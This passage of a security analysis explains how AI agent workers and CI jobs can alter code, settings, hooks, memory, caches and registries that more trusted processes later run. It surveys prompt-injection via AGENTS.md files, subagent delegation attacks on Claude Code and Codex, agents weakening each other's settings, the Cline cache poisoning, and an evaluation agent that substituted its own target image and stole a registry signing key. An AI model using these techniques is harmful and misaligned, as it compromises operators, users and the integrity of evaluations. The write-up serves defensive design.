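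Most of the escapes didn't depend on changing code that an orchestrator runs, so the figure of 10 out of 12 doesn't measure how often a worker could do that. CAI ran its container with nearly unlimited privileges. DarkMoon and PentAGI gave the container access to Docker's controls, which can create new containers with access to the whole host. AIRecon's worker could reach an unprotected interface of the orchestrator, which would then run code on the host. RedAmon's partial escape was an ordinary confused-deputy failure, in which a service with permission to start containers started one that the worker had chosen.

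However, Pasquini and colleagues also found that some workers could write to paths from which a more trusted process later loaded code or settings. They call this the critical failure in how these harnesses shared files. They describe three examples in detail:

| Harness | What the worker could change | What used it later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | A settings folder shared with the host | The part of the harness on the host, at its next start | Code ran under the operator's account, with the operator's model keys |
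| PentestGPT | A settings file on a volume that survived restarts | The orchestrator, at its next start | Code ran with the orchestrator's authority |
| RedAmon | The source code of its tool servers, shared with the host | The worker's own tool server, at its next start | The attacker regained the worker after a reset |

PentestAgent is the closest case to `sign_release`. The worker could not read the operator's keys, but it could change a file that named programs for the host to start, and the host started them with those keys in their environment. PentestGPT's orchestrator and worker were less separate because both ran in one container under one account. In both cases the worker changed a settings file that named commands to run, which had the same effect as changing a function.

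RedAmon shows that an attacker can change code without gaining authority. Only the worker ran the altered tool servers, so changing them gave the attacker no new permissions. The change did let the attacker regain control after a container reset, because the altered source was stored on the host, where the reset didn't remove it, and the new container loaded it again.

The researchers report lasting control through altered code or settings in 10 of the 12 harnesses. This is closer than the host figure to a count of harnesses with writable code, but it still overstates the problem, because an attacker who reaches the host by any route can then alter the harness. The researchers chose popular tools for a field in which workers often need unusual network privileges, so the rates may be lower for ordinary coding or release agents. All four work at Cracken, which has a commercial interest in the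 subject because it sells an AI security platform, but they describe the flaws in enough detail for others to check them.

Seven of the harnesses had guardrails meant to block dangerous commands or forbidden targets, but none worked once the attacker's code was running in the worker. Every guardrail checked the actions the model requested, and nothing checked what the worker's code then did. A check on the release agent's call to `sign_release` would have the same weakness.

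### What separated the harnesses that resisted

The researchers could not reliably reach the host in two harnesses, STRIX and Artemis. They don't explain why, but their tables don't list either harness as giving its container full privileges, access to Docker's controls, direct use of the host's network or a shared folder from the host. That may explain the result, because each of the five fully documented container escapes relied on at least one of these. STRIX did give its worker extra network privileges, so a harness can apparently allow some special privileges and still contain the worker.

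STRIX also withheld its keys from the worker and did not preserve the agent's memory between sessions, so an attacker had no obvious place to plant something that would affect a later session. Artemis protected the host but not its secrets, and the attacker could obtain the keys for its language model. That would be a failure for a project whose main concern is a signing key. Artemis also preserved memory between sessions, which an attacker could use to influence the agent later, though less reliably than by changing its code.

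This is weak evidence, because there were only two such harnesses and they differed from the others in many ways. Failing to find a reliable escape also doesn't prove that none exists.

### The proposed architecture

Pasquini and colleagues propose a design that assumes an attacker already controls the worker. The worker runs in a sandbox with few privileges and no secrets. The orchestrator runs elsewhere, on a separate network, and uses any keys on the worker's behalf. It should itself run as few tools as possible, since each one gives a manipulated model a way to act with the orchestrator's permissions. Even a tool for saving reports could overwrite the orchestrator's own files if it accepted any file name, as Hardy's compiler did.

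The two sides share no folders. When the worker delivers a file, a transfer tool copies it into an isolated folder on the orchestrator's side, where a person or a program can inspect it before it is used. This would have prevented all three cases in the table above, because the worker could not have written directly to anything that a later process loads.

Some security tools need special network privileges, so the design uses privilege separation and puts them in separate containers that accept only specific requests. The requests leave out any option that would let the worker supply code, since that would give it those privileges. A proxy outside the worker blocks connections to forbidden addresses, following rules that the worker cannot change. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, slides on an earlier stage of the work, Pasquini and Bazyli add that the model should never decide when to enforce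 a rule.

In the signing example, the design would keep `sign_release` and its key on the release agent's side and let the test worker return only results. The paper reports no test of a system built this way, though each measure addresses an attack that worked on at least one harness. The worker could still misuse whatever network access the rules allow.

A file copied through a controlled channel can still be unsafe to run. If the release agent loads a helper script it received from the worker, the worker gains the agent's authority, just as it would through a shared folder. The researchers therefore suggest that a person approve new skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can use. They doubt this would work for entries in an agent's memory, because agents write them too often for anyone to review each one.

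## Instruction, settings and memory files that agents obey

Even if all of the release agent's program files are read-only, the test worker may still be able to control the agent, because an AI agent acts on many files that aren't programs. It reads instructions when it starts, follows settings that determine which actions need approval, and rereads notes it saved earlier. E(p) is an upper bound only if these files count as things the agent "runs".

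### What an agent runs besides its code

The harness follows some of these files mechanically, as it would code. The model reads the others as text and usually follows them, but it may not.

| Object | When it takes effect | What acts on it | Whose authority applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup instructions | When a session starts in a folder | The model interprets them | The agent's, within its settings and sandbox |
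| Permission settings | When the agent next starts | The harness applies them | They set how much of the harness's authority the agent can use |
| Hooks | At a set event, such as the start of a session | The harness executes them | The harness's account |
| Tool definitions | When the harness connects the tool | The harness starts the tool's program, and the model reads its description | The harness's account for the program, the agent's for the description |
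| Skills | A summary at the start, the rest on use | The model interprets them and may run their scripts | The agent's |
| Scheduled tasks | At a set time | The harness sends them to the model as a new request | The agent's at that time |
| Stored memory | Before later model calls | The model interprets it | The agent's |

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically, without input from the model. If the test worker can add a hook, the harness will run it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks, skills and the settings for local tools often run outside the sandbox that confines the agent's other commands. When the worker's hook runs outside the sandbox, the worker gains the authority of the harness's account, just as it would by editing `sign_release` in the library form.

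Someone who edits text that the model reads gains at most the abilities of the agent's tools, and only if the model follows the edited text. Loosening permission settings doesn't run anything by itself, but it increases what every other edit can achieve.

A single edit to an agent's memory or skills can have a lasting effect. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, adds its startup file, skill instructions and earlier conversation to the model's context before each call. OpenClaw also treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. In one case in the paper, a malicious skill carried out its attack without passing through OpenClaw's checks on commands.

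Text written for the model can also lead it to change what the harness executes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, loads project instructions from files with this name at startup. Websites can save files to the Downloads folder without asking, and Codex follows instructions there once the user has worked in that folder. In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malicious program, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90 per cent of attempts. It first changed its settings for the whole computer so that every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Deleting the planted file would not undo this, because the command is now in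 the settings.

A program that already runs beside the agent can also write these instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team built a malicious library for a project that Codex was working on. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. That seems mostly right, since the library could already run code in Codex's environment. But the file also let the library influence how Codex described the change, so a reviewer who relied on the summary would miss the delay.

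### How text gains standing with the model

Developers train models to give more weight to instructions from some sources than from others. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the sources into three levels. The tool level covers files and other material that tools return, the user level covers the user's requests, and the "system-effective" level covers instructions that rank above those requests, such as the system prompt.

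The level at which a startup file loads depends on the harness. AGENTS.md loads at the user level in Codex but at the system-effective level in Kimi and OpenCode. Permission to write to this file may therefore give more influence over one agent than over another.

Text can also move to a higher privilege level after it reaches the agent, when the harness builds a new context for the model. He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation. It happens, for example, when an agent delegates work to a subagent, which has its own context. The harness presents the main agent's instructions to the subagent as a user message, even if the main agent copied them from a stranger's file.

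In one demonstration, instructions in a repository told Codex to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. Codex read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. When the instructions told Codex to delegate the job to a subagent, the subagent started the server. The researchers then turned on automatic permission review, in which another model decides whether each action may go ahead. That model rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

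The main experiment covered six coding harnesses and 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a service's key or deleting a database. The attacker controlled only ordinary files in the repository, which the agents read at the tool level, and the malicious code was in plain view. An objective counted as achieved if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. These are the results without permission review:

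| Harness and model | Achieved by the best of three older methods | Achieved through delegation | Success per attempt with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
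| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Three of the harnesses offer automatic review. With review turned on, the older methods achieved no objectives on any of the three, while delegation still achieved all 13 on each.

He and colleagues also got agents to install a custom subagent, whose system prompt the harness would load in later sessions. When this prompt stated the harmful change openly and there was no review, Claude Code achieved none of the 13 objectives, Codex and Kimi seven each, Gemini CLI eight, Qwen Code 11 and OpenCode all 13. When the prompt referred to a separate script that contained the harmful code, every harness achieved all 13, with or without review. The prompt also limited how many steps the subagent could take, which discouraged it from inspecting the script.

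Scheduled tasks and persistent goals, which the harness resends to the model until they are complete, produced the same kind of escalation. All 13 objectives succeeded in each of the four combinations of harness and mechanism the researchers tested. In Claude Code, the text of a scheduled task reaches the working agent but not the reviewer, so the reviewer judges an action without seeing the request behind it.

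These results don't isolate the effect of the instruction level. The older methods used different wording, and a subagent also lacks the main agent's information about where the command came from. The Codex demonstration compared the same request in two contexts, but it was a single case and the subagent lacked that information there too. The counts out of 13 also don't show how often attempts failed, which on Claude Code was about two-thirds of the time.

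The text influenced a model that already had powerful tools. When automatic review was on, it also obtained the reviewer's approval, which the action needed to run. The text gained no operating-system permission, despite the word "root" in the study's title.

He and colleagues blame harnesses for discarding the record of where text came from. If the harness kept that record through delegation, the subagent and the reviewer could tell that the user had not asked for the action. He and colleagues don't test this fix. The record would also have to be kept in every summary and saved note. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule for checking everyone who contributed to an action depends on a similar record.

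### When one stage writes what the next obeys

Automated workflows often split a job so that the part that reads strangers' text has no valuable permissions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security explained that this can fail when the stages share a workspace, because a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote there as trusted context.

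His example from OpenAI's GitHub repository resembles the two-step path to the signing key. Notes on his August talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe a workflow for spotting duplicate bug reports. In the first stage, Codex classified a report that anyone could have written. An ordinary program then checked the classification. In the second stage, Codex used a GitHub token to apply a label. Both stages worked in the same copy of the repository.

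Meged showed that a malicious report could get the first stage to write an AGENTS.md file. The program checked only the classification, so it found nothing wrong. The second stage then loaded the attacker's instructions while it held the token.

According to the notes, OpenAI had given the first stage no tools, so it is surprising that that stage could write a file. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) attributes the flaw to a mistake in how Codex decided which files to make read-only, which may partly explain this. It also reports that the vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published them.

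OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. Protecting AGENTS.md blocks only attacks that use that file. Separate copies also stop the first job from leaving any other file for the second to obey, including types that a later version of Codex might start loading.

Earlier versions of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, automatically trusted a workspace's settings and environment variables when they ran in automated workflows, according to Penligent, a security vendor summarising Google's advisory. In a public repository, an outsider may be able to supply the files that contain these. The fixed version loads them only after someone marks the folder as trusted. This helps only if that person knows who can write to the folder, and it does not protect against malicious changes made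 later.

Meged also found flaws in Anthropic's agent, and he suspects that harnesses across the industry share the same mistaken assumption. Three vendors are a small sample, and Novee has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds AI agents for security testing. But his advice for finding such flaws, which doesn't depend on how common they are, is to trace every path by which something an agent can influence reaches a later stage with different privileges. This is the same as drawing the arrows for E(p) with instructions and settings included.

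### Agents that change one another's settings

Developers increasingly use several coding agents in the same repository, each with its own settings. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex together. Each generally refused to weaken its own settings but would weaken the other's. The changes took effect when the affected agent next started.

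The sandboxes often made an agent's own settings read-only but left the rest of the repository writable, including the other agent's settings. An agent could therefore weaken the other agent's restrictions without breaking out of its own sandbox.

Kaplan credits Johann Rehberger with an earlier demonstration. Kaplan reports no success rates, so his test shows that the attack was possible in March 2026 but not how reliably it worked. Both agents had become more cautious about their own settings than earlier versions were, and they may since have become more cautious about each other's settings.

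### Settings under an administrator's control

The most direct fix is to keep settings outside the shared workspace, in a place only an administrator can change. Claude Code and Codex both support this. An administrator can, for example, forbid the mode in which Claude Code skips its permission prompts, or limit which sandbox modes Codex may use. The test worker cannot turn off those restrictions by editing the project's settings, because the administrator's settings take precedence.

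Kaplan points out that neither product is locked down this way by default. An administrator has to configure each agent separately and find every setting that matters, which is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA describes a design that depends less on the individual harness. A controlling program creates a restricted environment before the agent starts, and the harness, its tools and its plugins all run inside it. Subagents get their own environments, with limits they cannot exceed.

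Central control makes ordinary development harder. OpenAI describes keeping AGENTS.md, skills and their scripts in the repository, and says this has made recurring engineering work faster and more accurate. A developer who changes how the tests run can update the agent's instructions in the same change. If those instructions belong to an administrator, the developer has to wait, and the agent may meanwhile follow instructions that no longer fit the code. Asking a person to approve every edit doesn't easily solve this, because, as NVIDIA warns, people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

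A project can avoid some of this burden by treating files differently according to what acts on them. It can keep permission settings, hooks and the commands that start tools outside the workspace, because the harness applies them without any judgment and developers probably change them less often. Project descriptions and most skills can stay in the repository. The release agent would load only versions a maintainer had approved, while a coding agent with few permissions could use the latest ones.

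Memory doesn't fit this arrangement well, because the agent has to write it while it works. A release agent can probably start each release with an empty memory, but a coding assistant that did the same would be much less useful. Its memory may have to remain writable, and the project would then have to limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

### Whether a well-trained model would refuse

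One reply is that a good enough model will recognise a harmful edit and refuse to make or obey it, and some evidence supports this. In He and colleagues' tests, none of the older methods achieved more than one objective on five of the six harnesses, and Claude Code rejected every openly harmful instruction, even in a subagent's system prompt. Forever Security's researchers also found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex.

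However, "much harder" still meant that Claude followed their planted file in about half of their attempts. The file contained an instruction to save a small settings change that would send Claude's requests, with the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. A failure rate like this is a serious problem when an attacker can keep trying. The rate that He and colleagues reported for Claude Code with delegation, 31.7 per cent per attempt, would give an attacker about a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

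Refusals also depend on how much of the plan is in the model's context. Kaplan found that both agents usually refused when given the whole plan, but each carried out its part when given only that part. Better training might help, but a model cannot act on information that isn't in its context.

In the signing example, the model may never get a chance to refuse. The test worker is an ordinary program that can write to a shared file without going through a model. If the file is a hook, the harness then executes it, also without going through a model. A model's refusal can stop the attack only if the model has to make the change or interpret the result.

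By contrast, if an enforced permission denies the worker write access to a file, rewording or repeating the request doesn't help. The worker would have to find a flaw in the enforcement or another way to the file. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox in Codex limits what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Automatic review still depends on a model's judgment, although it can look like an enforced permission because the harness reliably blocks whatever the reviewer rejects. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that people routinely get around such model judges, and recommends fixed controls that the model cannot change.

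Fixed controls also fail when their rules are wrong, as Codex's did when they left AGENTS.md writable. A model's caution is still useful because the model may notice a harmful instruction in a file that nobody thought to protect. But a project should include an arrow in E(p) even if it expects the model to refuse.

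## Shared caches, registries and permission to deploy functions

The test worker may be able to change what the release agent runs even if the two are on different machines and share no folder, account or memory. Projects move code between machines through build caches, package registries and deployment services. Each of these stores code under a name for others to run, so anyone who can change which code the name refers to has an arrow in E(p) to whoever runs that code.

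### A cache that jobs share

A build cache keeps files that take a long time to produce or download, such as the packages a project needs to compile. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for projects on GitHub, provides one. A job stores files under a name, and later jobs restore them by that name. The restored files often include code that the later job runs.

According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, access to a cache depends on the branch or tag that a run uses, "not on the identity of the workflow or job". A workflow is a file that defines jobs and the events that start them. A job that sorts bug reports and a job that publishes releases can therefore share a cache when both run on the project's main branch, even if they have very different permissions. GitHub restores cached files exactly as a job stored them and advises projects to treat them as untrusted input.

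In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2024) described a case that closely resembles `sign_release`. A locked-down job shared a cache with a release job that could use the project's release-signing key. Anyone who controlled the locked-down job could alter the cached files and so run code in the release job. The project has since fixed this.

### The Cline release pipeline

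Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job in which an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, read and answered new bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by filing a report, and the agent could run shell commands. The job could write to bug reports and read the source code, but not change it. Its only valuable secret was a key for Anthropic's models.

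The agent's job ran on the main branch, as did a nightly job that published test versions of Cline. The nightly job restored packages from the cache and held the publishing tokens. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan explained how an outsider could use the first job to attack the second. Instructions in the title of a bug report would lead the agent to run the outsider's code, which would put altered packages in the cache. The nightly job would then restore those packages and run them with access to the publishing tokens.

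The first step is a misleading request, and the second changes code without involving a model. A more cautious model might have refused to run the outsider's code, but anyone who found another way to run code in the triage job would have had the same access to the cache.

GitHub did not let jobs overwrite cache entries, but it discarded old entries when the cache grew too large, and a job could then store different content under a discarded entry's name. Khan adds that GitHub had begun discarding entries much faster in November 2025, which made the attack considerably easier even though nobody had changed Cline's permissions.

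The nightly job's tokens could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied tokens to the publisher rather than to one extension, so a token for the nightly extension could also publish the main one. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both nightly and production versions of its command-line tool. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied to the production workflow, which someone with a stolen nightly token could bypass.

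### What the Cline attacker is known to have done

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, after getting no substantive reply. He had reproduced only the first step, in a copy of the repository, and described the rest as what an attacker could do. The evidence about what somebody then did to the real project is uneven:

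| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider planted instructions for the triage agent | A bug report of 28 January, recovered from public GitHub records |
| Someone altered the cache that the nightly job used | Unusual failures in that job between 31 January and 3 February |
| Someone took the publishing tokens | An anonymous email of 10 February that claimed to have them, and the later use of one |
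| Someone published an unauthorised version | Confirmation from Cline |

The source for the recovered bug report is *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an AI-assisted investigation. The bug report used instructions very similar to those in Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible. Bargury concludes that the account behind the report also took the tokens and published the package. The timing fits, but the public records he describes don't show the theft or connect the account to the publication. Khan recognised the failures in the nightly job as typical of his own research tool, but he couldn't tell how whoever caused them had got in.

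In *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's Saoud Rizwan likewise says an attacker could have used the route through the cache. He confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same version and time. The cache is the most likely source of the token, but neither Khan nor Rizwan proves it.

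Version 2.3.0 added a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, on the user's computer, but was otherwise identical to the previous version. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. It also checked its other releases and found no more unauthorised ones.

Neither account gives a download count, but Rescana, a security company, reports about 4,000 downloads and credits the figure to another company, StepSecurity. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems rather than people. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. However, the same token could have been used just as easily to publish a harmful program.

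Cline removed the triage job and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes of Khan's post, eight days before the unauthorised release. But it deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. On 11 February the company told Khan that it had revoked everything. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a list.

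### Separating caches by trust

Cline no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones that GitHub Actions issues to a particular run. Short-lived tokens would probably have prevented the February publication, because a token stolen in January or early February would have expired by then. They offer much less protection if the attacker's code is already running in the release job when the job receives the token.

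According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes on 11 May 2026. An outsider's proposed change had started a job that could write to the project's shared cache. The attacker then took a short-lived publishing token from the memory of a running job and used it immediately. Nobody had modified the publishing workflow, and the registry correctly recognised the token as TanStack's. InfoQ (2026) notes that the attacker never directly compromised any npm credentials.

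According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack turned off its caches and stopped using the event that had let outsiders start the job. Turning off the caches was probably the more important fix, because until late June GitHub also gave cache write access to some jobs started by the replacement event, including jobs that followed an outsider's proposed change.

GitHub then changed the service itself, announcing the change on 26 June in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). A job now gets read-only access to the cache if people who aren't collaborators on the project can trigger the event that starts it, and it runs in the context of the main branch and uses that branch's cache. Previously, every job could write to the cache. Under the new rule, Cline's triage job could have restored cached packages but not replaced them.

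A job that loses write access still runs, but it cannot save new files to the cache. Projects that relied on such jobs to fill the cache need a separate job, started by an event that only trusted people can trigger. The restriction requires little extra work and protects projects even if their maintainers don't understand the attack.

The rule depends on who can start a job, but a trusted event can start a job that runs untrusted code. When a maintainer adds code to the main branch, for example, the resulting test job can still write to the cache. If that job installs a compromised package, the package can alter what the release job later restores. Khan had warned in 2024 that dependencies could be used this way.

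A check on who can start a job may also be wrong. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes such a case at Amazon in its chapter *Serverless, Low-Code & CI/CD Pipelines*. Amazon used a list of trusted accounts to decide whose proposed changes could start certain builds, but the filter compared account numbers too loosely, and researchers at Wiz registered an account that passed. Their build obtained a token with administrative rights over the source code of a widely used Amazon software kit. Amazon corrected the filters within 48 hours of the report in August 2025 and added an approval step.

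For these reasons, release jobs should have no shared cache, or one that only equally trusted jobs can write to. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, also advises against using caches in release workflows. If a project must use one, the documentation suggests giving each workflow's entries distinct names, but this alone is weak protection because a job with write access can choose any name. Without a cache, the release job has to download or rebuild its packages each time, which typically takes a few extra minutes. Khan considers the added security worth the delay, which seems right because a cache that less trusted jobs can write to puts the publishing token at risk.

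### When a trusted name points to different content

A registry stores packages or container images for other machines to fetch. A container image is the set of files a container starts from, including the programs it will run. People usually request a package or image by name and version, so whoever controls what the name points to controls the code they receive. Cline's compromise became a registry attack when someone used the stolen token to publish a version containing an added script. When users installed Cline from npm as usual, the script ran on their computers with their permissions.

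In the incident OpenAI described in August 2026, the substitution took place in a private registry. The company ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's registry product, so that AI agents under evaluation could install software without contacting public registries. The same copy also supplied the container images for some of the systems the agents had to attack in their tests.

From 9 July, an agent in one of these evaluations tried to replace a trusted image belonging to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Other evaluation runs had placed agent-controlled content in an outside account. A previously unknown flaw in Artifactory let the agent store that content in the registry's cache under the trusted image's name. The outside account, the new content and the trusted name were visible to different parts of the system, but a machine requesting the CyberGym image would have received no indication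 that the name now pointed to different content.

The target container for the agent's own test was at risk. If OpenAI's evaluation system had created or restarted such a container, it could have automatically fetched and run the substitute. The agent would then have controlled the system it was supposed to break into, and could have completed the task without solving it as intended.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded, but it found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the substituted image. If the company's records were incomplete, a workload could have done so without being detected. The substitution played no part in the agents' later attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

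The main harm here might have been a false result rather than access to a new secret. A target container exists for an agent to attack, and OpenAI does not suggest that this one held valuable credentials. But the evaluators would have recorded a success that was weak evidence of the ability they were measuring. The same substitution would have been much more serious for an image that a release job or production service used.

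Cline's triage job could write to the cache by design, but OpenAI's agent had to exploit a flaw to reach the trusted image. A list of the permissions that OpenAI meant to grant would therefore not have included this path. After an earlier compromise of Artifactory, OpenAI had tightened access on 5 and 6 July by removing a shared credential from new workloads, blocking the vulnerable routes it knew about and restricting the requests that agents could make. Three days later, the agent started its attack on the image through a different flaw.

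### Code that runs inside the registry

On 13 July, the agents also ran code inside the registry itself by getting Artifactory to process a malicious package. The code obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' tokens. The agents could then create tokens that Artifactory accepted as genuine.

Keeping the key away from callers did not protect it from code running inside, as with an edited `sign_release` in the service form. The agents also left key material in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, using a different model, found the key, which still worked, and used it to regain administrator access.

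OpenAI eventually cut the research environment off from Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster and its storage, and worked with JFrog to check the fixes. Removing Artifactory is more reliable than blocking harmful requests one at a time, but agents that need packages will still need a controlled way to get them.

### Limiting who can publish under a name

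A project can often start with less drastic limits. Only the release job should be able to publish under the names that users and release jobs trust, and test versions should have their own names and a separate publishing account. Khan recommended this for Cline, and it would have stopped a stolen nightly token from publishing a production version. The attacker could still have reached people who had chosen to install nightly versions.

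Low-trust workloads can use a separate registry that contains only the packages they need and supplies nothing to more trusted machines. This is safer than giving them read-only access to the main registry, because a flaw like the one in Artifactory could let them write to it. Maintaining two registries takes more work, and someone has to decide which packages may move from the less trusted one to the other.

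These limits don't help if a build can get the package from somewhere else. Many organisations keep internal packages in a private registry, but their builds may also search a public one for the same names. If the build tool picks the highest version from either registry, anyone who can publish a higher version on the public one can get their code into the build. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

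*Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes how the security company Tenable found this problem in Google's own builds of Cloud Composer, a service for running scheduled workflows. Google had also recommended the same risky arrangement to customers in its documentation. It fixed the builds and changed the advice.

The public registry let an outsider change the code without touching the genuine package, just as a folder that Python searches too early can. Builds should therefore look for internal package names only in the private registry. They can also request a package by a hash of its contents, so a substitute won't match.

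### Replacing a function that keeps its identity

A cloud function is code that a cloud provider runs when somebody calls it. The customer supplies the code and attaches an identity, and the provider gives the running code credentials for that identity. The customer doesn't manage the machine or need to store a password in the code.

Suppose the project runs `sign_release` as a cloud function. The function's identity is allowed to use the signing key, and the release agent is only allowed to call the function. A deployment job is allowed to update the function's code but not to use the key. An attacker who takes over the deployment job can replace the code with a version that signs the attacker's files. The provider will run the new code under the same identity, so it can use the key.

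The new code can also copy any secrets that the identity is allowed to read. If the identity is only allowed to request signatures from a separate key service, the code can misuse the key but not copy it. This is the service form again, except that the low-trust workload has permission to update the function instead of permission to edit a file.

Replacing the code may also let the attacker act under a second identity. The provider may need to build new code before running it, which can involve installing packages and running their scripts. The build runs under its own identity, which can have more permissions than the finished function.

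Tenable disclosed a case of this in Google Cloud Functions in 2024 and named it ConfusedFunction. Creating or updating a function started a build under a default account with broad permissions. Someone with permission only to deploy functions could supply code that ran during the build and so gain that account's permissions. Google later changed the default account for new deployments, but existing deployments were not switched automatically.

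Builds had the same problem as functions. According to *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, anyone who could run a build in Google's Cloud Build could inherit the broad permissions of its default account, and Google long treated this as intended behaviour. That position has some logic, because a build has to run its author's code under some identity. But it means customers should grant permission to run a build only to people they would trust with that account.

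### Updating code without a deployment permission

A person can sometimes change deployed code without permission to deploy it. If a service automatically fetches its code from a storage folder or source-code repository, permission to write there is enough.

Unit 42, a security research group, demonstrated the problem in a Microsoft service that ran workflows with Apache Airflow. Each workflow was a Python file, and the service automatically imported them from a linked repository or storage account. Someone with permission to write there could therefore run code as the service. By default, the service's identity had administrator rights over the cluster of machines it ran on, and customers could not change this.

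Microsoft rated the problem low severity because the effects were confined to the researchers' own cluster. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* disputes this because every customer had the same default and the service reused one of its internal certificates across deployments. Even if the effects were confined to one cluster, permission to write to a storage folder gave a customer's employee far more than the ability to store files. The customer could limit who wrote there, but only Microsoft could reduce the identity's permissions.

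### The cross-service confused deputy

Cloud documentation usually uses "confused deputy" for a different problem, in which one customer gets a provider's service to use another customer's role (an identity with a set of permissions). This may be possible when a customer lets the service use a role without limiting whose requests the service can use it for.

Datadog's researchers found such a case in AppSync, an Amazon service that connects applications to data. AppSync was supposed to accept a role only from the customer who owned it, but a flaw in that check let a caller name another customer's role. AppSync then used that role to read the other customer's data. As with Hardy's compiler, the caller only had to supply a name in a request and didn't need to change the service's code.

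| | Cross-service confused deputy | Updated function |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to name another customer's role in a request | A way to change the function's code |
| Code that misuses the authority | The provider's original code | The attacker's code |
| Effect of limiting the role to one account or resource | Blocks requests made for other customers | None, if the function belongs to that account and is that resource |
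| Effect of limiting who can update the function | None | Blocks the change |

Amazon lets customers add a condition to a role so that a service can use it only on behalf of a particular account or resource. Such a condition would have protected the roles in the AppSync case even though Amazon's own check failed. It would not protect against an altered `sign_release`, because the altered function still runs in the right account and is the resource that the condition names.

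Both failures can appear in a log as normal use by a trusted service. In the AppSync case, the victim's records listed AppSync, with no trace of the attacker's account. After a function update, the records of key use would likewise list the function. An investigator would also need the record of who updated the code, and would have to know when the update happened.

### Deployment rights as rights to an identity

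A project should give permission to update a function only to people and jobs that it would allow to use the function's identity directly. Providers can help by requiring permission both to update the function and to use its identity whenever somebody deploys new code. If a provider checks permission to use the identity only when somebody first attaches it, a person who can update the function but lacks that permission can still use the identity by replacing the code.

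The same rule applies to the build account and to any folder, repository or registry that the function gets its code from. Giving each function its own identity, with only the permissions it needs, limits the damage from a bad update. However, a bad update to `sign_release` could still misuse the permission to sign files, because the function needs that permission to work.

This rule is inconvenient because many projects use one automated job to deploy everything. A job that can update thirty functions has the combined authority of their identities, however carefully the project has limited each one. The project can use a separate job for its most sensitive functions and require a maintainer to approve those deployments. Developers can still deploy the other functions as often as they like.

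A deployment job can prove which repository it belongs to and receive temporary cloud credentials in return, which avoids storing a permanent password. Unit 42 found policies that accepted any repository in an organisation, so an attacker who took over a job in an unimportant repository could obtain production credentials. A policy that names the exact repository prevents this, but it doesn't protect against an authorised job running malicious code, as the TanStack case showed.

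## Keeping the secret and the caller's authority out of the function

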